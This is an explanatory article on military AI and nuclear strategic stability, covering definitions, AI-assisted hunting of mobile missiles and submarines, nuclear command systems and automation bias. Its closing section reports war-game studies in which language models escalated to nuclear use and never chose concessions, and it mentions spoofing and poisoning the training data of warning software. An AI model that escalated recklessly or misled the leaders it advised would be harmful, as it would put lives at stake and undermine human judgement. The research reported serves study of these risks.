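# Military AI and strategic stability: national oversight, shared rules and cooperation between great powers

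## What strategic stability means and where AI enters

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have no strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to keep building arms against each other. The idea grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and specialists now apply it to relations among the United States, Russia and China. Military artificial intelligence (AI) affects it because software that finds targets, advises commanders or steers weapons can change what a government believes it could destroy, or lose, in the first hours of a war. AI has most of this effect by changing how existing missiles, radars and submarines perform and how people decide whether to use them.

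### First strikes and second strikes

Discussions of strategic stability usually start with the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), in which the two governments set the aims of their next arms talks. They would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and put offensive and defensive arms into an appropriate relationship. They did not define strategic stability outright.

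A government has a first-strike incentive when it expects to fare less badly in a nuclear war by attacking first than by waiting. An opponent's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, removes that incentive. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea, because an attacker who cannot find it must expect it to retaliate.

The two governments also promised to put fewer warheads on each missile, which reduces the incentive to strike first in a crisis. In a hypothetical case, each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Either side could then destroy all 100 of the opponent's missiles with 20 of its own and keep 80 in reserve, so each has reason to fire before it loses the chance. If each missile carried only one warhead, destroying 100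 silos would take 200 missiles. An attacker that fired all 100 of its missiles would destroy only half the opponent's force and have none left. Stability therefore depends on how forces are built as well as on how large they are.

Specialists divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a crisis. It is low if a leader who hears that enemy missiles may be on their way must launch her own within minutes or lose them. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build or deploy more weapons in peacetime. It is low if one state's new missile interceptors lead its rival to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm them.

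One part of strategic stability can improve while the other worsens. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical specialist, describes an example. China long kept an arsenal so small that it could hardly have survived a nuclear attack, and it protected those weapons partly by hiding how many it had. As American detection improved, China added submarine-launched and mobile land-based missiles. The author regards this growth as restoring China's ability to retaliate, which favours crisis stability, but he acknowledges that it worries some American experts. He also explains that a missile shield can look threatening because, if an American first strike destroyed most of China's weapons, a small number of interceptors could stop the rest.

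In the 1990 statement, the two governments also said they wanted measures against nuclear war arising from accident, miscalculation, terrorism "or unexpected technological breakthrough". They had no particular technology in mind, but the wording could cover a later one such as AI.

### Two meanings of one term

On 25 June 2016 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed a joint statement in Beijing that gave strategic stability a much broader meaning. Russia and China circulated it at the United Nations in *Lettre datée du 8 juillet 2016, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Churkin and Wu, 2016). The two presidents objected that the world generally treats strategic stability as a purely military idea about nuclear weapons. They proposed to treat it as a condition of international relations, with a political and a military side. Politically, states should observe the UN Charter's rules on the use of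 force, respect one another's legitimate interests and stay out of one another's political affairs. Militarily, they should keep only the forces their security requires and avoid steps, such as enlarging alliances, that others might see as a threat and feel forced to answer. In much of the rest of the statement, they complained about missile defences, long-range precision weapons and the arming of space. China Daily (2016) reported that the statement called the nuclear-centred concept outdated, but Xi and Putin criticised it only as too narrow.

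The broad meaning of strategic stability includes the narrow one. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), Beijing and Moscow again protested against expanding alliances. But they also defended the link between offensive and defensive arms as a central principle of strategic stability, much as Washington and Moscow had treated it in 1990. The statement's only sentence on military AI is about the need for further cooperation.

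Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave the broad meaning a more academic form in 2019. Her paper *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* traces a shift from nuclear strategic stability to what she calls complex strategic stability, which covers the whole strategic relationship, including economic interdependence, and involves more actors than the two superpowers. She reads the 1990 statement as describing an equilibrium of forces, though "equilibrium" is her word. Her account of the narrow sense, which she takes from Russian experts, also stresses rough equality between forces. Equality is a different test from the absence of a reason to strike first, because a much smaller arsenal can remove that reason if enough of it would survive an attack.

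The division only partly follows national borders. The Brookings author describes two Chinese schools. The holistic school is influential among diplomats and scholars of international relations, while the reductionist school, to which he belongs, considers only the incentives for nuclear attack and arms racing. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes that Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine defined several key terms but used "strategic stability" without defining it.

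The meaning given to strategic stability determines what negotiators can discuss. Under the narrow meaning, they can discuss warheads, interceptors and submarines, and AI where it affects these. Under the broad meaning, they can discuss alliances, and conceivably the controls on technology exports that Beijing and Moscow also condemned in 2025. Governments that agree to "stability talks" without agreeing on the meaning may expect to discuss different things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes such a mismatch in the strategic stability dialogue between the United States and Russia, which ran into difficulty over a Russian proposal that NATO stop enlarging. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

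Between the United States and China, the term has a further meaning. At a meeting of some 80 experts and officials, reported by the Hawaii research institute Pacific Forum (2019), Chinese participants treated American use of "strategic stability" as a key sign of readiness to concede mutual vulnerability, that is, to accept that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. Washington has not decided whether to concede this. According to the Brookings author, opponents fear that a China sure of its nuclear deterrent would behave more aggressively with conventional forces. He adds that George W. Bush's government had the topic of strategic stability removed from the agenda of a long-running US–China arms control conference.

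Carnegie Endowment (2022) argued that the United States and China would first have to recognise their mutual vulnerability and then agree on a definition of strategic stability to guide their forces and diplomacy. An article for China-US Focus lists the lack of an agreed definition as the first of three reasons Beijing had held back from official talks on the subject.

The United States and China have since adopted the phrase "strategic stability" without its definition. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Daily Sabah's *US reaction subdued after China lauds 'new positioning' in ties* (2026) reported that Xi described a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with measured competition and controllable differences. The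 Arms Control Association, in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), judged that the phrase concerned politics and economics as much as the military balance. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, which she called a "mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity helps leaders who want to agree, but the phrase alone commits neither government to anything about nuclear forces or AI.

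### What military AI covers

AI is relevant to strategic stability even when the term is defined narrowly. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the SIPRI volume that contains Cai's essay, uses a definition in which countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. This definition covers only the ability to deter, but it allows for any threat to that ability, including software.

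The volume uses "artificial intelligence" for a wide set of computational techniques that let machines solve problems only humans had solved before. Many are forms of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Negotiators cannot count AI as they count missiles, because these techniques enable military capabilities but are not weapon systems in themselves, as Imbrie and Kania point out in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

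One use of AI is recognition, such as searching satellite photographs for missile launchers or picking out the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea. Cai singles out automatic target recognition and the merging of data from many sensors as developments that could weaken the survivability of nuclear forces, though she concedes that they remain extremely difficult.

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions for a human who formally decides. In Cai's hypothetical example, a system used before a battle should be able to simulate both sides' forces, estimate the probabilities of different strategies' outcomes, and help commanders choose a plan.

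Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, although states dispute the exact definition. Imbrie and Kania cite reports of Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead and navigate by itself, but a craft that navigates by itself does not necessarily choose its own target.

In cyber operations, AI can search code for flaws and repair or exploit them faster than people could. Cai expected that such tools might be used more than other weapons because they do not kill directly, and that medium-sized, technologically advanced countries might gain the most from them.

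She hardly mentions language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, in her essay. She treats language processing mainly as a way to handle audio signals. Language models span the other categories, since the same model can summarise intelligence reports, draft options for a commander and write code for a cyberattack.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

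The most sensitive place to use any of this software is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Details vary by country, but the sequence is broadly similar. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals are real. The political leader consults advisers and decides whether to launch. If the leader orders a launch, the crews of submarines, bombers or land-based missiles receive a coded order and check that it is genuine before acting.

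Nuclear command and warning systems must deliver a real order even after an attack has wrecked part of the network, but must never let a false alarm or a forged order lead to a launch. These two demands conflict. Saalman's volume counts command and control and early warning as parts of a nuclear weapon system, alongside the warheads and missiles, so an error in a warning computer is a nuclear problem even if no warhead is moved.

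AI could be used at nearly every step, to recognize what sensors detect or to support decisions by officers and the leader. Cai thinks it might lower the risk of a mistaken launch when used for early warning, but could either lower or raise that risk when used as a "trusted adviser" in command. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep one of these steps, the decision to use nuclear weapons, under human control.

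### Technical, behavioural and institutional factors

Cai identifies five paths by which AI can affect stability: nuclear weapons, conventional forces, a country's wider economic and scientific strength, the behaviour through which conflicts escalate, and the anxiety of governments that fear falling behind. The same application can strengthen or weaken stability. Software that tracks missiles more accurately may calm rivals by making them more transparent to each other, but in a crisis it may add to the tension, and a flaw or a hack could make nuclear war much more likely. Cai concludes that AI's effect on stability may be negative in most cases. She argues from plausible mechanisms, using workshop discussions and the work of other scholars, and the positive and negative marks in her tables are judgements rather than measurements.

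Cai also divides stability itself into three factors, which she takes from a 2008 master's thesis on anti-satellite weapons, and this division is more useful for thinking about remedies. Technical factors are the material basis of stability, including the size of nuclear forces, how modern conventional forces are and, increasingly, the quality of a country's AI. Behavioural factors are what states do with that material. Cai calls them catalysts because conduct can amplify or reduce the material's power. For example, a state can fly the same reconnaissance drone over its own coast or over a rival's missile base, with different effects on stability. Institutional factors are the norms and arrangements that develop as states deal with one another, and over time they can change both what states build and how they act.

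She has a proposal for each. On the technical side, countries could study AI systems' weaknesses together. On the behavioural side, the major powers should set up a crisis communication channel and plan how to respond to what machines learn, judge and carry out. On the institutional side, they should jointly build mechanisms to stop the illegal spread and malicious use of AI, regulate its military application and prevent excessive dependence on it.

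Nearly all of this concerns what states do together, but much of the control over military AI lies inside each state. Under national oversight, an office, board or procedure approves, tests or restricts a state's own military AI, so this oversight works first on the technical factors. Shared guidelines are institutional in Cai's sense, because a group of states uses them to set common expectations for military AI, in a binding treaty or in something looser. Direct cooperation between great powers aims mostly at behaviour, for instance through a hotline, an agreement on handling incidents, or a joint commitment about nuclear decisions. A single measure can affect more than one kind of factor. For example, a domestic rule that an officer must confirm every target changes both the machine's design and the officer's conduct, and it becomes an institution if enough other states copy it.

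## How AI could weaken confidence in nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state can protect its missiles by burying them in hardened silos, owning too many for any attack to destroy, or moving and hiding them. Hiding works only while the opponent cannot find a missile truck in a forest or a submarine in an ocean. Machine learning could make them easier to find because it is good at detecting faint signals in large amounts of data. An attacker would still have to complete several steps to destroy a hidden force, and the defender can disrupt each of them.

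### Hunting a missile launcher

Large trucks carry road-mobile missiles, raise them upright and fire them. An attacker would start by searching for them with satellite cameras and radars that cover wide areas, drones that can watch a smaller area for hours, and listening stations that pick up radio signals. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how crews hide the missiles. Crews drive in short bursts at night or under cloud, and they park in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage.

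Radar works through cloud and darkness, so a large fleet of radar satellites is the most obvious answer to these tactics. MacDonald (2021) simulated such fleets and the attacks they would support in his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system. The number of satellites needed is a weaker objection now than in 2021. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the US Space Force had already launched satellites that help track targets on land and at sea, and that satellites built to track ground targets could follow as soon as 2028. Machi (2026), in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*, reported that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, was using a fleet of hundreds for this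 kind of work. Neither report shows that the satellites can follow a nuclear launcher whose crew is trying to hide it, and MacDonald's point about countermeasures still applies.

The attacker must then combine what the sensors collect, a step known as data fusion. A radar may detect a moving vehicle and a camera may photograph one ten minutes later, and software has to work out whether they are the same vehicle. AI probably helps most at this step, because according to Winter-Levy the United States already collects more data than its analysts can process. But the attacker loses track of a launcher whenever it enters a tunnel and several similar trucks come out.

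Recognition means telling a launcher from other vehicles. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a developer has plenty of pictures to train a program. But other heavy trucks far outnumber launchers, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a region holds 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy trucks, and a program flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other trucks. It would flag 99 real launchers and 1,000 other trucks. Decoys built to look and move like launchers would add more false alarms.

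Someone must then pass the location to a weapon, which must arrive before the launcher leaves. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km, so if it can drive in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead could destroy a launcher within 3 km, the attacker would need about 45 warheads to cover that circle, even ignoring overlaps. With a delay of ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres and the attacker needs about five. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. Because the area grows with the square of the delay, software that saves minutes in processing matters, but it cannot shorten the flight. An armed drone or aircraft already overhead avoids most of the delay if the attacker controls the airspace.

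### Hunting a missile submarine

The search for submarines often begins at a chokepoint, a narrow passage they must cross to reach open water. The best known is the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the US Navy listened for Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sensors placed at chokepoints in advance could give early warning of a passing submarine. Chokepoints do not help much against American submarines, which can sail straight into the Atlantic or Pacific. British and Chinese submarines pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks that watching even these would take so many sensors that engineers would first need better batteries and smaller electronics.

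Once the submarine is through, something has to follow it. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could in principle do this, but they are small, carry little power and must stay quiet themselves. Because seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, they must also surface to report the submarine's position, and may lose track of it when they do.

In the search for submarines, AI contributes most directly to pattern recognition. Software could combine sonar recordings, measurements of the small disturbances that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and radar images of faint wakes on the surface. Horowitz cites Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort that sought to build large ocean datasets and train programs to track submarines better than people do. But only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are growing quieter while commercial shipping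 makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker to mislead the attacker's software.

Finally, the attacker must sink every submarine at about the same time. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would not win any meaningful victory. He cites a recent paper in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

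### Why China and Russia have more to fear

China and Russia field mobile land missiles, while the United States, Britain and France do not. According to Winter-Levy, Washington regarded nuclear weapons on public roads as politically unacceptable, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. Better tracking of missile trucks therefore threatens China and Russia, which cannot threaten the Western powers in the same way. Still, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the United States, China and Russia as all sharply increasing their investment in the technology.

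Russia can absorb more of this pressure than China because it has far more weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that in March 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads assigned to its long-range and shorter-range forces. However, its programme to replace land-based missiles is running late.

China's position looks weaker in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) after Israel's 2025 campaign against Iranian missile launchers. It applies the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang's 2020 model to an American first strike on China's forces. China is on course to add some 350 missile silos by the 2030s, but anyone can find silos in commercial satellite images, and in the model at most two or three silo-based missiles survive. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times. Its submarines are much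 noisier than American or Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States.

Most of China's ability to retaliate therefore depends on truck-mounted missiles. In peacetime they sit in known garrisons, where few would survive an attack. If China dispersed them beforehand, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive an American strike in the 2030s. Those warheads could still devastate American cities, but they are few enough that advocates of better missile defence hope to intercept them. This estimate relies on detection probabilities from Wu's study and assumes that American surveillance keeps improving, so it is better evidence of why Chinese planners worry than of what would happen.

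Before modern AI, Chinese specialists already worried that their nuclear missiles might not survive an attack. Li (2007) concluded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that the DF-31, a Chinese road-mobile missile, was not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal. He also doubted that a proposed space radar could track the missile's launchers continuously.

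### How many must survive

An attacker's improved ability to find launchers can frighten the defender without assuring the attacker that a strike would destroy them all, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The average number of survivors is 100 times the chance that a given launcher survives. The chance that none survives is the chance of destroying a given launcher, raised to the power of 100.

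| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 2 | about 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 90% |

Raising the probability of destroying each launcher from 0.90 to 0.98 reduces the expected number of survivors by four-fifths. This would alarm the defender, particularly if the attacker also has interceptors that could stop two missiles but not ten. Yet the attacker would still face about an 87 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a probability of about 0.999 for each launcher. These figures exclude submarines and bombers, which the attacker would have to deal with in the same hour.

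The assumption that outcomes are independent is doubtful, because the same satellites and software might be used to find every target. Suppose instead that the system succeeds or fails as a whole, destroying all 100 launchers 98 per cent of the time and none the other 2 per cent. The average number of survivors is still two, but the chance that none survives rises from 13 to 98 per cent. Real failures would fall between these extremes. A decoy that works against the software once might work everywhere, which would leave many launchers intact. A flaw shared by all the launchers, such as a radio signal that gives away their position, would expose them together.

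Attackers cannot measure the correlation beforehand, because they cannot rehearse the strike against the real force. Winter-Levy makes this point about submarines and about cyberattacks on command networks. An estimate of 98 per cent would have to come from exercises and simulations, and the defender would try to make the conditions of a real strike different from the simulated ones.

Specialists also disagree about how survivable an arsenal must be to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. On that view, the relationship in the table's 0.98 row is still stable. A Chinese planner who expects two missiles to survive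 and then face an American missile shield may disagree.

### The case for alarm and its critics

The most influential case for alarm treats AI as one of several technologies that add to the danger. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was steadily removing states' ability to hide and protect nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of the paper, they estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. This made hiding more important, but better sensors and faster data processing were making it harder. They noted that submarines had not always been safe, since the United States had at times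 followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Jan Ludvik, a security scholar in Prague, accepted the trend but thought that Lieber and Press might have exaggerated how easily an attacker could find mobile forces. They had mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, noted that they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Because current capabilities are secret, their evidence that submarines have been vulnerable came from the Cold War, and it does not show that submarines are vulnerable now. Lieber and Press expected the strongest states to be able to keep survivable forces and weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

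Recent wars offer mixed evidence on whether mobile missiles can be found and destroyed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025, after years of infiltration and with drones smuggled into the country beforehand. It claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and Iranian salvoes later shrank from 150 missiles to a few tens. That is a serious loss for a state that relies on conventional missiles, but by Israel's own count about two-thirds of the launchers survived, and a nuclear attacker would need to destroy a far larger share. CSIS acknowledges that the United States could not count on controlling the air over China. If Washington held back half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, a nuclear strike on China would also use up too many of the rest. Despite its bleak estimate of how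 much of China's nuclear force would survive, CSIS concludes that such a strike remains very difficult.

Those who expect AI to overcome these obstacles rely more on future inventions than on today's sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 article published by AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation, acknowledges that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now. The attacker would have to find and destroy every missile submarine within minutes, while also destroying the mobile launchers and preventing the victim from firing on warning before the first warhead lands. As the title indicates, the article's concern is that one state's AI might move far ahead of its rivals'.

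MacDonald's and Stefanick's reassurance depends on the defender having time to respond with netting, decoys or quieter submarines. According to historical research that Winter-Levy cites, the Soviet Union may have been slow to adapt its submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the US Navy tracked them well for part of that time. A sudden advance in AI could create a similar period of vulnerability. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve far faster than rivals can adapt, could change her view. Even then, many countermeasures are simple. A state can hang nets over its roads or buy faster trucks without advanced AI, and it can start before its opponent makes any breakthrough. On present evidence, AI is more likely to reduce the number of Chinese launchers that survive than to find every submarine at sea.

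### Confidence and dangerous uses of AI

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour of a war may accept the risk of an accident in return for the speed of an unreliable warning program or the endurance of a nuclear-armed drone. Those benefits matter little to a government that trusts its submarines to survive.

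Horowitz offers some supporting cases. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system, and the US Air Force chose to keep crews on its new nuclear-capable bomber. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also find automation tempting. He says the question is empirical and still unsettled, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

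Russia is a difficult case for Horowitz's argument. With thousands of warheads, it should be among the states most confident of being able to retaliate. Horowitz explains its interest in uncrewed weapons by its sense of inferiority in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about a second strike. China, if the CSIS estimate is roughly right, has good reason to worry about its second strike, so by Horowitz's argument it should be more willing to accept risky automation. Yet it has joined the United States in saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement is easy to make and does not cover every use of AI in nuclear forces, so it is only weak evidence against his argument.

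The type of government also complicates the comparison. Horowitz notes that autocratic rulers often distrust their soldiers and might welcome machines that carry out orders without them. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their choices cannot show whether fear of a first strike or fear of disloyal officers matters more.

His argument is stronger as a claim about what governments believe than about what AI can do. A government acts on what it thinks would survive an attack, and it cannot observe how well its rival's secret tracking works. If Beijing wrongly believed that American software could follow its launchers, it would have the same reasons to disperse them early or loosen its controls as if the software worked. An attacker can also misjudge its own tracking. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which users first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and only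 later judge it correctly. He expects the early period to be the most dangerous, because leaders who overrate their surveillance may take chances in a crisis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is also most likely then.

The vulnerability of a nuclear arsenal has not been enough to cause an attack. Ludvik points out that great powers have several times considered destroying a small rival's nuclear weapons, but none of those crises ended in such a strike. He attributes this restraint to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

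Outsiders can rarely measure a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, which makes explanations based on that confidence hard to test. An analyst who infers that Russia lacks confidence because it is building Poseidon, and then cites that lack of confidence to explain Poseidon, is reasoning in a circle. The writings of a state's strategists about their own forces are better evidence. Chinese strategists have expressed growing concern that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces, which suggests that China lacks confidence in its ability to retaliate.

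Measures that make one state more confident can also make its rival less confident. The United States can be cautious about AI in its own nuclear command while funding programs that search for other countries' submarines. Horowitz warns that tracking these submarines may appeal to a navy but still increase instability by weakening the rival's confidence in its second strike. By his argument, the rival would then be more willing to take risks with AI.

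## How AI could speed up or distort decisions in a crisis

A state whose weapons would survive any attack can still start a nuclear war if its leaders wrongly believe that an attack has begun. AI could make that mistake more or less likely at each step from the sensor that detects a launch to the leader who decides how to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the near-term danger is that AI will worsen human decisions, not that a machine will start a war by itself.

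### A false alarm and the officer who doubted it

In 1983 Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles, five of them according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. That may be too strong, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do with his report. But Petrov had a good reason for doubt that the computer could not take into account. Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and they would have provoked retaliation with thousands of warheads.

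Oko's error shows that computerised warning systems can fail even without machine learning, which would add new ways of failing. A machine-learning program needs many examples, and there are no records of nuclear missile attacks. Missile tests and space launches provide real data, but usually on single rockets in peacetime. Developers would therefore have to train the program largely on simulated attacks, and it might learn features of the simulation that a real attack would not have. Horowitz warns that such programs fail unpredictably in situations their training did not cover. Their output often includes a confidence score, but the score comes from the same training and so may also be unreliable in those situations.

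How much an officer should trust a warning program depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the program detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In peacetime, if the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In a severe crisis, if that chance rises to one in 100, about 99 alarms in 100 are real, and the officer would be right to take an alarm seriously. But a crisis also brings jamming, dispersing forces and unusual flights, which the simulated data may not have included. If these raise the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, only about half the alarms are real. The officer cannot know which rate applies, because nobody has measured it under those conditions.

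Someone could also deceive the program deliberately. Horowitz lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and poisoning its training data, and says third parties as well as adversaries could do this. A rival planning an attack would want to hide its launches. It would have little reason to fake them, since that might provoke a real strike on itself. That risk would not deter a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight.

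After the warning centre has judged the signals, officers and advisers summarise events for the leader. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* treats early warning and decision support as much riskier uses of AI than, for example, modelling how warheads age, because they involve urgent judgements with grave consequences. Military leaders usually describe more modest uses. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, spoke of automating data collection, streamlining processing and sharing data with allies more quickly. The article objects that today's AI can present false information as fact, which could lead to flawed recommendations.

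Even these modest uses affect what a leader knows. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across the nuclear command system, and beyond it, may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Suppose a language model condenses a dozen reports into one page and omits that three of them rely on the same faulty satellite. Even though the model recommended nothing, the leader would mistake one error for three independent confirmations.

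### How people treat a machine's advice

Petrov's example is reassuring only if the next officer would also be willing to overrule the system. Horowitz describes two ways that safeguard could disappear. A military that trusted its software completely might cut the number of watch officers or remove them from the process. Or it might keep them, but automation bias would make them less likely to suspect an error.

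The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this tendency in the 1990s by giving some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The participants without the aid performed better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct. Petrov avoided this second error in 1983 when he judged his warning system's alert to be false.

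Trained crews make such errors too. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot at friendly aircraft, which Horowitz attributes to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. This happened with a fielded weapon in a real war, so it resembles conditions in a warning centre more closely than a laboratory task does.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a survey experiment in 2024 on automation bias in national-security decisions, with respondents in several countries. They found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it and more prone to automation bias. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Greater knowledge reduced the problem. The experiment supports training as a remedy, but it can't be used to estimate how often a military's own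 officers would be misled, because survey respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer and a watch officer may train on one system for months.

A rule that an officer must confirm every warning protects a state only to the extent that the officer is willing to reject warnings. If she accepts 95 per cent of false alarms as real, her check removes one false alarm in 20. In peacetime the check will also look more effective than it is, because nearly every alarm is false and she has time to telephone another radar station.

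### Language models in simulated crises

Because decision-support systems may use language models, researchers have tested what these models recommend in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two early experiments, both from 2024 and using models that are now outdated. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

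In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play longer crises against each other. In each game, two players led invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

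At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the options involved concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

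Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In scenarios without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. This result is the most relevant to a crisis, when leaders may have only minutes to decide. But Payne set deadlines in only some scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

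Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed. Some of the criticism concerns a rule that Payne added to represent accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

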